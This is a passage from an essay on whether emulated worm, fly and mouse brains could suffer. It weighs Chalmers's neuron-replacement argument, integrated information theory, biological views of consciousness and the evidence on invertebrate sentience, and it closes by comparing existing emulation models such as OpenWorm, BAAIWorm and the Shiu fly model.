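The magazine concludes that argument can't settle the matter because the three men start from different axioms. Chalmers thinks argument can at least show that one side's position is harder to accept than it looks.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, asks us to imagine someone at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of this person's neurons with a silicon chip that takes in the same signals and gives out the same signals. Then they replace its neighbour, and so on until the whole brain is silicon. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of the red and the throb of the headache. The argument has four premises:

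1. A chip could do everything that a neuron does for its neighbours, so the brain's organisation would stay the same throughout.
2. If the silicon brain felt nothing, experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way.
3. It would not vanish suddenly, because then swapping a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience.
4. It would not fade, because then someone halfway through would be thinking clearly and yet be wrong about nearly everything they felt.

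It follows that the silicon brain feels what the original felt, including the headache. Chalmers says this is an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

The main objection to the first premise is that no chip could do a neuron's job, perhaps because what neurons do is not computable. Chalmers says that there is little evidence for this, and that his principle would hold anyway, since it covers only systems that share the brain's organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation. In such a world, the principle would not apply to an emulation, because no software would have that organisation.

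Critics of the second premise say the argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand at a time never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Chalmers replies that the puzzle depends on ignoring borderline cases. He allows a range of them in his own argument, and argues that they would be very strange.

Someone who rejects the third premise can point out that small causes sometimes have large effects. Chalmers answers that in known physical systems even a very steep change passes through intermediate values, so experience would still fade. A true jump would require a law unlike any fundamental law we know, and the point at which it happened would be arbitrary.

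Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. If feeling faded during the replacement, a person halfway through would complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only a slight twinge. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle instead imagines a patient who notices that they are going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to this horrified new belief, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

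Another objection is that real people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' ability to form beliefs is impaired, while the half-silicon person reasons perfectly well.

Harnad attacks a companion argument by Chalmers, in which surgeons install a silicon copy of one brain circuit and a switch between the two. If flipping the switch changed the person's experience of an apple from red to blue, they could not notice, because their thoughts and behaviour would go on exactly as before. Chalmers finds it absurd that someone paying full attention could miss such a large change. Harnad replies that Chalmers guaranteed the person would not notice by stipulating that nothing in their functioning changes. Under that stipulation, the person would still say "I am feeling" even if the flip stopped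 them from feeling anything at all.

Harnad is right that the silence proves nothing, since Chalmers stipulated it in his thought experiment. But Chalmers points out that our molecules change all the time, so if experience depended on the material as well as the organisation, as Harnad allows, our own experiences might be flickering constantly without our noticing. Few people will want to believe that, though Harnad can accept it without contradicting himself.

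When applied to early emulations, the argument has a gap that neither of them discusses. The argument works because a half-silicon person would hold false beliefs about their experience, but a fly presumably has no beliefs about its experience. If its pain faded as surgeons replaced its neurons, the fly wouldn't be mistaken about anything, so the fourth premise would no longer describe anything absurd. To extend the argument to flies, a functionalist needs a further step, which is reasonable but relies on analogy: if organisation is what matters in people, it would be surprising if material mattered in insects.

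The surgeons also end up with a brain made of separate chips, not a program on one processor. Chalmers extends the argument by replacing each neuron with a tiny person, then letting these people take over one another's jobs until a single clerk does everything with written records. He thinks the system would still have experiences if it kept the same causal organisation, though the clerk would not share them. This is also his answer to the Chinese room. Someone who accepts that the brain made of chips has experiences could still deny that the system run by the clerk does.

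### Theories on which software might never feel

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. Φ can be high in a system with plenty of feedback, and it is zero if influence runs through the system in only one direction.

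On this theory, Φ belongs to the chip that runs a program, not to the program itself. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and a clock moves signals along narrow channels in fixed steps. According to the theory, such a chip amounts to many tiny systems with hardly any Φ each, whatever program it runs. If so, an emulation could match a brain's activity perfectly and feel nothing.

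But the theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. If engineers built a machine with a physical component for every neuron, connected as neurons are in the brain, its Φ could be high. The same fly model might then feel nothing on a rented server but something on brain-like hardware. A team that relies on this theory therefore has to check how its machine is built. Manufacturers call chips modelled on neural networks "neuromorphic", but the label isn't enough to go on, because some of these chips use one shared circuit to update many simulated neurons in turn.

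Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological functions. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all. If integrated information theory is right, an emulated person on an ordinary server would describe a toothache in the same words as the original person without feeling any pain. The theory's defenders accept this, but it leaves them with the same gap between feeling and judgement that Chalmers finds implausible.

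Anil Seth's essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* won the 2025 Berggruen Prize. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, Seth argues that consciousness is a property of living systems, not of computation, and gives four reasons why real artificial consciousness is unlikely and undesirable.

Seth's work on biological naturalism gives a reason for the rainstorm analogy. He argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep a body alive by predicting and controlling things like its temperature and blood chemistry, and that emotions are how this control feels from the inside. This makes his view especially relevant to suffering, which plausibly began as a sign that something was going wrong in a body. A functionalist might suggest giving the emulated fly a simulated body with simulated hunger, but Seth can answer that a simulated metabolism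 doesn't keep anything alive.

The link between feeling and bodily regulation is plausible for animals and may explain how feelings arose in living things, but it doesn't show that nothing else could have them. Seth's "unlikely" also leaves some probability, so citing him to show that the risk is zero overstates his claim.

In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) questions whether copying a person's connectome would copy their mind. He finds that two leading theories of consciousness would allow it because both are functionalist. One requires the mind to represent its own states, and the other requires information to be widely available within the mind. A third, which he calls the biological theory and associates with the philosopher Ned Block, is not functionalist. It holds that consciousness arises from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms,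 and that this hardware is essential.

Some evidence for the biological theory comes from a memory experiment. People glance at three rows of four letters. If they are then cued to report one row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously see all the letters but can use only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for use. Other researchers dispute this reading. Even if Block is right, the result counts against one functional account of consciousness and doesn't show that consciousness needs cells. Some other function, such as feedback within the visual areas, might explain the result.

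Mandelbaum puts more weight on neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. They can switch a whole circuit on or off, or turn a neuron that fires steadily into one that fires in bursts. In *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. In an article Mandelbaum quotes, Lichtman and Joshua Morgan similarly observed that drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations "probably without any modification to the connectome".

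Mandelbaum says that anyone who takes this evidence seriously must choose between the biological theory and "subneural" functionalism, on which the functions that matter lie below the level of whole neurons. He doesn't conclude that the biological theory is true. The choice matters greatly for suffering risk, because subneural functionalism allows a program to feel if it copies the chemistry's effects, while the biological theory rules out feeling in any ordinary program.

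The evidence about neuromodulators doesn't favour either option, because a program can calculate how serotonin changes a neuron's firing. The evidence does show that wiring alone is not enough, but emulation researchers already knew that, as the 2008 roadmap's list of levels makes clear. The blog post *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* similarly complains that two of Mandelbaum's three main claims are true but long known, and that the third is false.

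None of these positions has enough support to justify confidence that software cannot feel, though they justify some doubt that it can. Chomanski doesn't try to settle the dispute, but thinks emulation is likely enough to succeed that its ethics deserve serious attention.

### Who can use this dismissal consistently

Advocates of uploading contradict themselves if they dismiss the risk of suffering by claiming that a simulation cannot feel. Bostrom and Shulman avoid the contradiction by citing Searle's paper as an example of the views they reject.

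Being unsure about uploading doesn't remove the problem. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg wrote that the feasibility of emulation depends on functionalism, among other things, and that the programme can be seen as an attempt to test such assumptions. Suppose an investor with this attitude thinks there is a 60% chance that an uploaded person would be conscious. An uploaded person is software, so the investor must accept at least a 60% chance that some software can feel, and at most a 40% chance that none can. The investor can't then tell an ethics board that a fly emulation is 95% certain to feel nothing *because* it is software.

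Advocates of uploading could use integrated information theory to argue that today's animal models feel nothing because they run on ordinary servers, while uploaded people will feel because they will run on brain-like machines. This position is consistent, but they would have to give up cheap uploading on ordinary computers. They would also have to reconsider whether animal models can feel as soon as anyone moved one to the new hardware.

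People who only want a research tool are in a different position. The physicist Adrian Kent thinks that a computer emulation might reproduce all of a person's behaviour without being conscious. He notes in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that its consciousness follows only if one takes a functionalist view of consciousness. A team that agrees with him is consistent, but it still has to give outsiders some reason to think that feeling, like wetness, is not produced by simulating it. The best available reasons justify doubting that an emulation would feel, but not being certain that it wouldn't.

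A functionalist who thinks that feelings depend on molecular detail can also say, without contradiction, that today's fly models feel nothing. This resembles Searle's claim, but the functionalist's reason is that the models are too crude, and that objection would no longer apply if modellers added the missing chemistry.

### Finding out which claim a speaker is making

When someone says that a model is "just a simulation", it helps to ask whether a perfect simulation, one that copied a feeling animal down to the last molecule and ran on an ordinary computer, could feel anything. If they say no, a second question is whether a machine with the same organisation, built from physical parts connected like a brain, could feel anything. Their answer shows whether they object to software or to everything that isn't alive.

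| View | Perfect copy on an ordinary computer | Same organisation in brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism, neuron level | Yes | Yes |
| Computational functionalism, molecular level | Yes | Yes, if the parts also do the molecules' work |
| Integrated information theory | No, or hardly anything | Possibly |
| Feeling is a physical process, but not necessarily a biological one | No | Possibly |
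| Feeling requires life | No | No |

Only people who answer no to the first question are claiming that a simulation cannot feel. The objection from people who answer yes is about the animal or the model.

Some common remarks are easy to sort this way. "It's only numbers in memory" would also be true of the perfect copy, so it belongs with Searle's argument. "It's only a wiring diagram" would not be true of the perfect copy, so it is an objection about missing detail. "It doesn't have a body" could be either, depending on whether the speaker thinks a simulated body would help. Seth would say it wouldn't, but a functionalist who thinks pain involves regulating a body might say it would.

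Another check is to ask whether an uploaded human would be conscious on the same machine. Someone who thinks the human would be conscious but the fly would not isn't objecting to software.

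## Checking the claim that worms and flies do not feel

Someone who accepts that an uploaded human would feel can still deny that an emulated worm would, on the ground that living worms feel nothing. The inference goes like this:

1. The animal has no experiences.
2. A faithful copy has the same functional organisation as the animal.
3. Anything with that organisation has whatever experiences the animal has, which in this case is none.
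4. So the copy feels nothing.

Functionalists can accept this, since the third step is just functionalism. The philosopher Jonathan Birch reasons similarly in *The Edge of Sentience*. He thinks that a full emulation of *C. elegans* would not currently be a serious candidate for sentience, because the worm itself isn't, but that a complete emulation of an insect or a mouse would be, if it behaved as the animal does.

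The inference applies only to copies. If developers train a flexible program on top of a connectome, as they did in some of the fly demonstrations that Mineault criticised, the facts about flies don't settle whether the added program feels anything. For a model that really is a copy, the inference depends entirely on its first step, the claim that the animals don't feel, and so on the evidence about animals.

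### What worms do when something harms them

*C. elegans* has nerve cells that detect harmful heat, touch and chemicals. *Behavioral response of Caenorhabditis elegans to localized thermal stimuli* reports that a crawling worm reverses when its head is heated and speeds up forwards when its tail is heated. The sequence of escape movements is "highly stereotypical", meaning that it unfolds in much the same way each time. Researchers have also used a laser to measure how strongly worms withdraw from heat. The review *Advancing Pain Understanding and Drug Discovery* reports that the withdrawal was much weaker in mutants with altered signalling chemicals or altered sensory neurons, but it warns against equating these responses with human pain.

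All of this could be nociception without pain. Morphine also changes how quickly worms respond to heat, which is more suggestive of pain, but a drug can dampen a reflex without relieving suffering.

Worms also learn. Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience* notes that they get used to repeated harmless stimuli, associate one stimulus with another, and can form long-term memories. This is weak evidence of feeling because very simple systems can learn too. Birch describes an experiment in which researchers isolated single neurons from a sea slug and found that a neuron fired more after a reward signal. If a single cell can do this, learning of that kind doesn't require sentience.

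Some of the worm's internal states outlast the stimulus. It has a form of sleep, and its hunger changes how it responds to danger. When a worm surrounded by food meets octanol, a repellent chemical, it turns away briefly and then comes back to look for more food. A hungry worm hesitates longer before retreating, but then stays away longer.

The most discussed experiments test whether worms trade one motive off against another. Researchers put a barrier of concentrated fructose or copper ions, both of which can damage worms, between a worm and a smell that signals food. According to Weir's summary in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* (2026), worms cross more readily when the barrier is weaker or the smell is stronger, and well-fed worms are choosier about which food to pursue. This looks like weighing a benefit against a harm. The psychologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure and pain evolved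 for this purpose, as a common currency that lets an animal compare different needs.

### Why most researchers doubt that worms feel

The worm's trade-offs look less impressive given how its nervous system probably produces them. In a version of the experiment with a surface that dries the worm out, hunger most likely works through a single inhibitory connection onto a neuron that detects the threat, so a hungrier worm detects less of the danger. Birch argues that a mechanism this direct gives no reason to think the worm represents the two options and compares them.

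Oressia Zalucki and colleagues traced the octanol response to a circuit of five neurons. Two sense the food and the octanol, two adjust the response, and one passes the command to the neurons that drive the muscles. As Weir explains, similar circuits in mammals control the stretch reflex in the spinal cord and early stages of vision, neither of which we feel.

This is good evidence that the trade-off doesn't require feeling, but weaker evidence that the worm has no feelings. A spinal reflex pulls a person's hand away from a hot pan, for example, and the person still feels pain from the burn.

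Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders at 55 °C, which varied in colour and sugar concentration. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones had plenty of sugar, but used them more as the sugar in the cool ones fell. They chose by colours they had learned, so their brains must have used memories of what each feeder offered. Brown and Birch, in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, would keep trade-offs as evidence but make the test stricter, for example by requiring the animal to weigh risks and opportunities in advance, and bees do better than worms on this stricter test.

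The neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein defend insect consciousness but exclude nematodes. Their reason in 2016 was that worms have no integrated model of the space around them. A hungry worm searches at random or follows a chemical gradient, and it can't head straight back to a place where it has found food.

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, give a more technical reason. They think that experience arises when an animal brings its senses, its bodily needs and what it has learned into one common framework, and uses this to estimate what each possible action would be worth. The estimate is a list of values, one for each need, and not a single score. Suppose that a bee has three options:

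- A offers 10 units of food and 0 of safety.
- B offers 0 units of food and 10 of safety.
- C offers 4 of each.

A bee that needs some of both should choose C. But an animal that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results will never choose C. If the two weights add up to 1, C always scores 4, while at least one of A and B scores 5 or more. This is true even if the weights change when the animal gets hungry. Klein and Barron think the worm's drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another, which amounts to adding up weighted scores, so the worm lacks the common framework.

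Their argument about worms has a gap. They assume that certain brain structures are *sufficient* for consciousness, then try to work out what those structures do. But a worm might feel by some other means, so to exclude worms they also need this kind of processing to be *necessary*, and they say much less in support of that.

### The case for taking worms seriously

Birch calls nematodes an "investigation priority", his term for animals that are not yet candidates for sentience but might become so after more research. The ring of about 185 neurons in the worm's head combines information from several senses, supports learning and decisions, and shows coordinated activity across the whole brain. He thinks the science of consciousness is too undeveloped for anyone to say that a nervous system is too small for sentience.

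Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) found in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* that worms choose between foods as if they were maximising economic utility. This is more orderly behaviour than people might expect, but a system can act as if it is maximising or minimising something without representing it, just as a ball rolling into a valley acts as if it is minimising its height.

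The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has argued that worms satisfy many of the criteria that Birch and others use to identify pain in animals. Irvine assumes that a nervous system of 302 neurons is too simple for consciousness, and so concludes that something is wrong with the criteria. A project team can't cite this argument as evidence that worms don't feel, because it starts from that assumption. Birch rejects the argument because he thinks that worms clearly meet only the criterion about nociception.

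Worms meet the weakest functionalist criterion for pain, which is having an inner state that harm causes and that drives avoidance. Anyone who denies that worms suffer must hold that pain has a richer role, perhaps one that involves comparing options or representing the body, so the denial depends on a theory as well as on experiments. Most theories that researchers apply to animals require more than the weakest criterion, and nobody has shown that worms meet those further requirements. It is therefore reasonable to think that worms probably don't feel, but the evidence doesn't support near-certainty.

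### What the number of neurons can tell us

The number of neurons isn't a functional criterion, because we can't learn what neurons do by counting them. So we can't skip these checks just because a worm has only 302 neurons.

People can be conscious without a cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps to control movement, even though it contains most of the brain's neurons. Lab-grown clusters of human brain cells can contain about a million neurons, far more than a fly has, but they lack the organisation of a brain.

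A few neurons can also do a good deal of processing. When *C. elegans* steers towards a smell, a single neuron does much of the computation. One part of that neuron's long fibre tracks the position of the head as it swings from side to side, another tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. Even if each of the worm's 302 neurons could only be on or off, together they would have 2³⁰² possible states, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, though almost all of them may be useless to the worm.

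Having few neurons does limit how many separate jobs a nervous system can do at once. If a theory requires detailed maps of the surroundings, a memory for past events and several specialised systems competing for attention, it is hard to see how the worm's 302 neurons could provide them all, especially since many are used for sensing or moving muscles. The low number is then indirect evidence that some functions are missing. Birch considers it "very weak evidence", and a team would do better to check for the functions themselves.

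Counting neurons doesn't give a natural cut-off either. The fly brain in Shiu and colleagues' model has about 420 times as many neurons as the worm, and a mouse brain, with roughly 70 million, has about 550 times as many as the fly. Anyone who dismisses both worms and flies because their brains are small needs to explain why the cut-off falls above the fly.

### What flies and other insects do

Entomologists used to have good reason to think that insects feel no pain. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it, and a half-dissected tsetse fly that flew in to feed. They knew of no insect that limped or protected an injured part of its body.

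These observations are striking, but they only concern cutting and crushing. The entomologist V. B. Wigglesworth had made similar observations but was still sure that insects could feel pain from some stimuli, such as high temperature. Birch suggests that nerve centres in the thorax and abdomen may deal with local injuries on their own, while the brain could still produce other kinds of bad experiences.

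In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) report that painful stimuli can leave fruit flies unusually vigilant and hypersensitive to things that didn't bother them before, much like people with chronic pain. This counts against the old view that insects are indifferent to injury. But nerves can become more sensitive without anyone feeling it, so the finding shows that flies have a lasting state with one of pain's functions, but not whether that state is unpleasant.

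Anyone who cites an insect's behaviour as evidence of feeling should check whether the behaviour needs a brain. Gibbons and colleagues' study of bumblebees provides good evidence that an insect's brain can control its responses to harmful heat, though the finding may not hold for flies. But *Designing Brains for Pain* points out that male flies can perform their courtship ritual headless. Headless cockroaches can also develop "learned helplessness", in which an animal stops trying to escape from shocks after finding that it can't. A body without a brain presumably doesn't despair, even if its behaviour looks like despair.

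The results of tests for anxiety-like states are harder to explain as reflexes. In one experiment with bumblebees, a blue target always offered sugar water and a green one never did. The researchers then showed the bees an ambiguous turquoise target. Bees that had received a surprise drop of only 5 microlitres of sugar water beforehand approached it faster than the others. Bees that had experienced a simulated predator attack were more hesitant about ambiguous targets. Researchers treat similar biases in rats as a sign of mood, and Birch notes that experimenters have repeatedly found them in fruit flies.

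Chittka and colleagues also mention that male flies seek out alcohol when deprived of chances to mate. This probably shouldn't be taken as a sign of misery, since the behaviour might come from a change in what the fly finds rewarding, without any accompanying mood. The judgement tests are better evidence because they show an earlier event affecting how an animal treats a different, ambiguous one, but they still can't show that the animal feels anxious.

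Flies also show more demanding forms of learning. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues taught them to connect a visual signal with an event that came after a gap. A distraction during the gap disrupted this learning, which suggests that the flies needed attention and some kind of working memory. In people, learning across a gap seems to depend on being aware of the signal. Unlike the human task, the fly version does not involve timing the response to match the event.

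### The central complex and the midbrain argument

Several of these abilities depend on two regions of the insect brain. The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about the value of things, and the central complex tracks its heading.

In a 2015 experiment, researchers held a fly in place on a polystyrene ball floating on a stream of air. As the fly walked, the ball turned and moved a virtual scene around it, while a microscope recorded activity in its brain. A brain region called the central complex worked like a compass. The fly's sense of its heading could persist for a while when its landmark was out of sight, so the fly wasn't just reacting to whatever was in front of it.

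Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, use findings like this to argue that insects have experiences:

1. In humans, the midbrain and nearby structures beneath the cortex are enough for the capacity to have experiences.
2. They are enough because they combine information about the world, the body and its movements into a single model from the animal's own point of view.
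3. The insect brain does the same kind of thing.
4. So insects have the capacity for experience too.

The first premise comes from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. Part of the evidence for it is that children born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing, can still respond to some of what happens around them. Cats and rodents can still orient by sight, defend themselves and play after surgeons remove their cortex.

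Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, reject this evidence. Merker described five of these children without examining images of their brains or testing their senses in a controlled way. Such children often keep some cortex, which might account for what he observed. Key and colleagues also point out that removing the superior colliculus, the midbrain's main visual area, only modestly affects sight in rodents and primates, whereas damage to the visual cortex makes people blind.

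Klein and Barron answered a similar objection in *Insect consciousness* (2016). They distinguish the capacity to have any experience from the contents of particular experiences. Damage to the visual cortex removes visual experience, but the patient still hears, thinks and feels pain. They add that an animal with a damaged cortex differs from one that never had a cortex, because mammals may have come to rely on the cortex for things that older structures once did alone.

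That is a fair reply about blindness, but it doesn't establish that the midbrain is enough by itself. Klein and Barron quote a study of people waking from anaesthesia, which found that "only minimal cortical activity is necessary" at the moment consciousness returns. Because some cortical activity is still present, the study doesn't settle whether the midbrain is enough.

Key and colleagues have their own account of what experience requires. A brain must monitor its own processing by predicting it:

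- A sensory pathway turns a stimulus S into a response R.
- A "forward model" receives a copy of S and predicts the response, R₁ = f(S). The brain uses the difference, R − R₁, to correct the model.
- A second forward model predicts the output of the first, using information from the rest of the brain, and broadcasts the result widely.

They argue that the human cortex has the connections for this and that the fly's brain doesn't, at least for harmful stimuli. They conclude that flies can't feel pain. Their requirement is functional, so an animal without a cortex could meet it if something else did this part of the cortex's job.

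They also acknowledge that they haven't proved that insects lack experience. They treat this claim as the null hypothesis, the default that stands until there is enough evidence against it. A null hypothesis can be false even if nobody has rejected it. A scientist can reasonably decline to call flies conscious on this basis, but a project team that says its model is safe because flies feel nothing is assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Evidence about how human brains produce experience also can't easily show that every other kind of brain must produce it the same way.

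The second premise of the midbrain argument matters especially for emulation because, as Birch points out, it requires feeling to depend on the general kind of computation a brain performs, not on the exact steps or the cells that carry them out. Klein and Barron say their theory isn't bound to biological systems, but they think a room-cleaning robot is unlikely to qualify just because someone can describe it as mapping its surroundings. They leave open whether any existing computer qualifies. Someone who accepts on these grounds that flies feel has already accepted that a very different brain can do what the human midbrain does, which makes it harder to insist that only living cells could.

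Even if the argument succeeds, it might not show that insects suffer. Andy Lamey observed in a commentary that Klein and Barron had argued for experience in general, not for pleasure or pain. Their 2025 theory partly addresses this by including how the insect brain makes things attractive or aversive. For instance, flies can learn about food only when they are hungry. Still, an aversive smell might make a fly turn away without feeling bad to it.

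### Birch's assessment and the New York Declaration

Birch leaves open which theory is right. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people identify risks to the animal's welfare. He thinks bees and fruit flies already qualify. He extends this to all adult insects because they have a central complex, though he admits that other experts could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. A candidate may not be sentient, and Birch doesn't say that flies probably feel.

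A group of researchers took a similar position in the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched at New York University on 19 April 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reports that the signatories find "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience" in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod mollusks, decapod crustaceans and insects". Despite the headline, the signatories didn't declare that insects are conscious, and they wrote about conscious experience, not suffering. They didn't name nematodes, although "at minimum" doesn't exclude them.

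More than 200 scientists signed the declaration at first, and the number later reached 480. One of the organisers explains in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that they chose a declaration over a review paper to show broad agreement. But they invited people to sign if they agreed, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many experts disagree. *Premature declarations on animal consciousness* criticises the text as an overstatement that could harm research. The declaration is best read as evidence that many specialists take insect consciousness seriously, so a team is wrong to say that "scientists agree that flies don't feel".

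The law is a much worse guide. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* notes that virtually no animal welfare laws anywhere protect insects, and worm researchers have listed the "absence of ethical constraints" among the advantages of working with *C. elegans*. A team can't learn what the animals feel from what the law allows, because lawmakers respond late, and to politics and cost as well as to evidence. The United Kingdom recognised crabs and lobsters as sentient only in 2021, though their capacity to feel was presumably the same before then. Before the 1980s, doctors also commonly operated on newborns without anaesthesia, partly because they assumed that newborns didn't feel meaningful pain.

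### How far this dismissal reaches

Whether researchers conclude that an animal can feel depends heavily on what they think feeling requires. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls holds one of the strictest views, attributing sentience only to animals with a kind of prefrontal cortex found in primates.

| What feeling requires | Worm | Adult fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A primate-type prefrontal cortex (Rolls) | No | No | No |
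| Cortex-like models that monitor the brain's own processing (Key and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| A midbrain-like system that models the animal in its world (Klein and Barron) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any inner state that harm causes and that drives avoidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the animal appears to meet the requirement, not that it certainly feels.

The worm has experiences only on the most permissive of these views. The answer for the fly changes between the two middle rows, where much of the scientific dispute lies. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a midbrain-like system is enough, and accepts that the fly has one, should give at least a 30% chance that flies have experiences. They could put the chance of suffering somewhat lower, but would need a reason to think that the fly's experiences never feel bad. They can't cite Key and colleagues to justify treating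 the chance as zero unless they are certain that Key and colleagues are right.

The fly's stage of life also matters. The central complex isn't fully developed in larvae, so Barron and Klein's argument doesn't extend to them, and Birch classes insect larvae, like nematodes, as investigation priorities. A team that emulates a larva has a somewhat better case for this dismissal than one that emulates an adult, but that case wouldn't apply to a later adult model.

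A team can hardly dismiss the risk by claiming that mice do not feel. The New York Declaration says there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals, and both the cortex view and the midbrain view include them. The team would have to rely on something like Rolls's theory, which would also imply that dogs and cats feel nothing. A team that models only a small piece of mouse brain may have good reason to think the piece can't feel, but that is a claim about its model, not about mice.

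## What present worm, fly and mouse models contain and leave out

A team that calls its model too crude to suffer is making a claim about the model's contents that outsiders can often check. Zanichelli and colleagues propose judging models on the accuracy of their wiring, the share of the animal's neurons they include, the detail of each neuron, whether connections change with experience, and the number of chemical signalling systems. They also scored published models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features they looked for are missing from every model.

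The table below covers the best-known models and two simulated flies from November 2026. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) created these flies by connecting wiring maps of the fly's brain and nerve cord to simulated bodies. A "point neuron" is a model neuron without a shape, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier. A "multicompartment" neuron consists of many small pieces, each with its own voltage.

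| Model | Neurons | Neuron model | Learning | Hormones and neuromodulators | Body | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm: OpenWorm | Up to 302 | Point or multicompartment | None | None | Muscles, but no sensory feedback as of 2018 | Basic crawling |
| Worm: BAAIWorm | 136 of 302 | Multicompartment, with 14 types of ion channel | None | None | 96 muscles, with sensory feedback | Match to recordings from five neurons; zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
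| Fly: Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 (brain) | Identical point neurons | None | None | None | 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about taste and grooming circuits |
| Fly: Eon Systems | About 140,000 (brain) | Identical point neurons | Largely missing | Largely missing | Jointed body with pre-trained controllers | Demonstration video only |
| Fly: Muñoz Arias | 155,858 (female) and 166,700 (male), brain and nerve cord | Identical point neurons | None | None | Walking and flying bodies | Feeding and a leg reflex, but not coordinated walking |
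| Mouse and rat: cortex simulations | 31,000 to about 9 million | Mostly multicompartment | Short-term at most | Mostly missing | None | Resemblance to some recorded activity |

### Why the worm is still unfinished

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, but no simulated worm does more than a small part of what a real one does.

OpenWorm started in 2011 and aims to model everything from ion channels to movement. Its simulated neurons drive a simulated body that can crawl. As of 2018, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, information flowed only from the neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback. Following chemicals, finding a preferred temperature and learning were goals for later.

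BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and 3D body, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and set the parameters of the others by functional group. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms. This resemblance is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because it is partly a product of the tuning and many different sets of synapse strengths can produce similar activity.

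A forty-year-old map has not been enough for several reasons. The original map combined data from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps show that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for a simulation.

The map also doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most worm neurons probably use graded voltages rather than spikes. To measure these voltages directly, researchers have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still and record from one or a few cells at a time. They have measured only a small subset of ion channels this way, so modellers borrow many values from other species.

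Some signals between neurons travel outside the wiring. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while they imaged the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often spread differently than one would expect from the wiring. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes any.

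A different approach is to train a neural network to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms, and their predictions stayed accurate for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. They estimated that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would predict the brain's activity without modeling the mechanism that produces it.

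The work also needs more kinds of expertise than any one laboratory has. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that worm research needed its own large institute to bring the specialists together.

### The 2024 fly brain model and its accuracy figure

Shiu and colleagues took the wiring of their fly model from a connectome and nearly everything else from earlier studies. They tuned only one number, the 0.275 mV by which a single synapse changes the next neuron's input. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

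In a typical experiment, the researchers made some of the model's sensory neurons fire and recorded which other neurons responded. Then they silenced the responding neurons one at a time to see which ones MN9 depended on. They compared the results with real flies, in which they could switch the same types of neuron on or off with light. As a control, they shuffled the model's connection strengths. The sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

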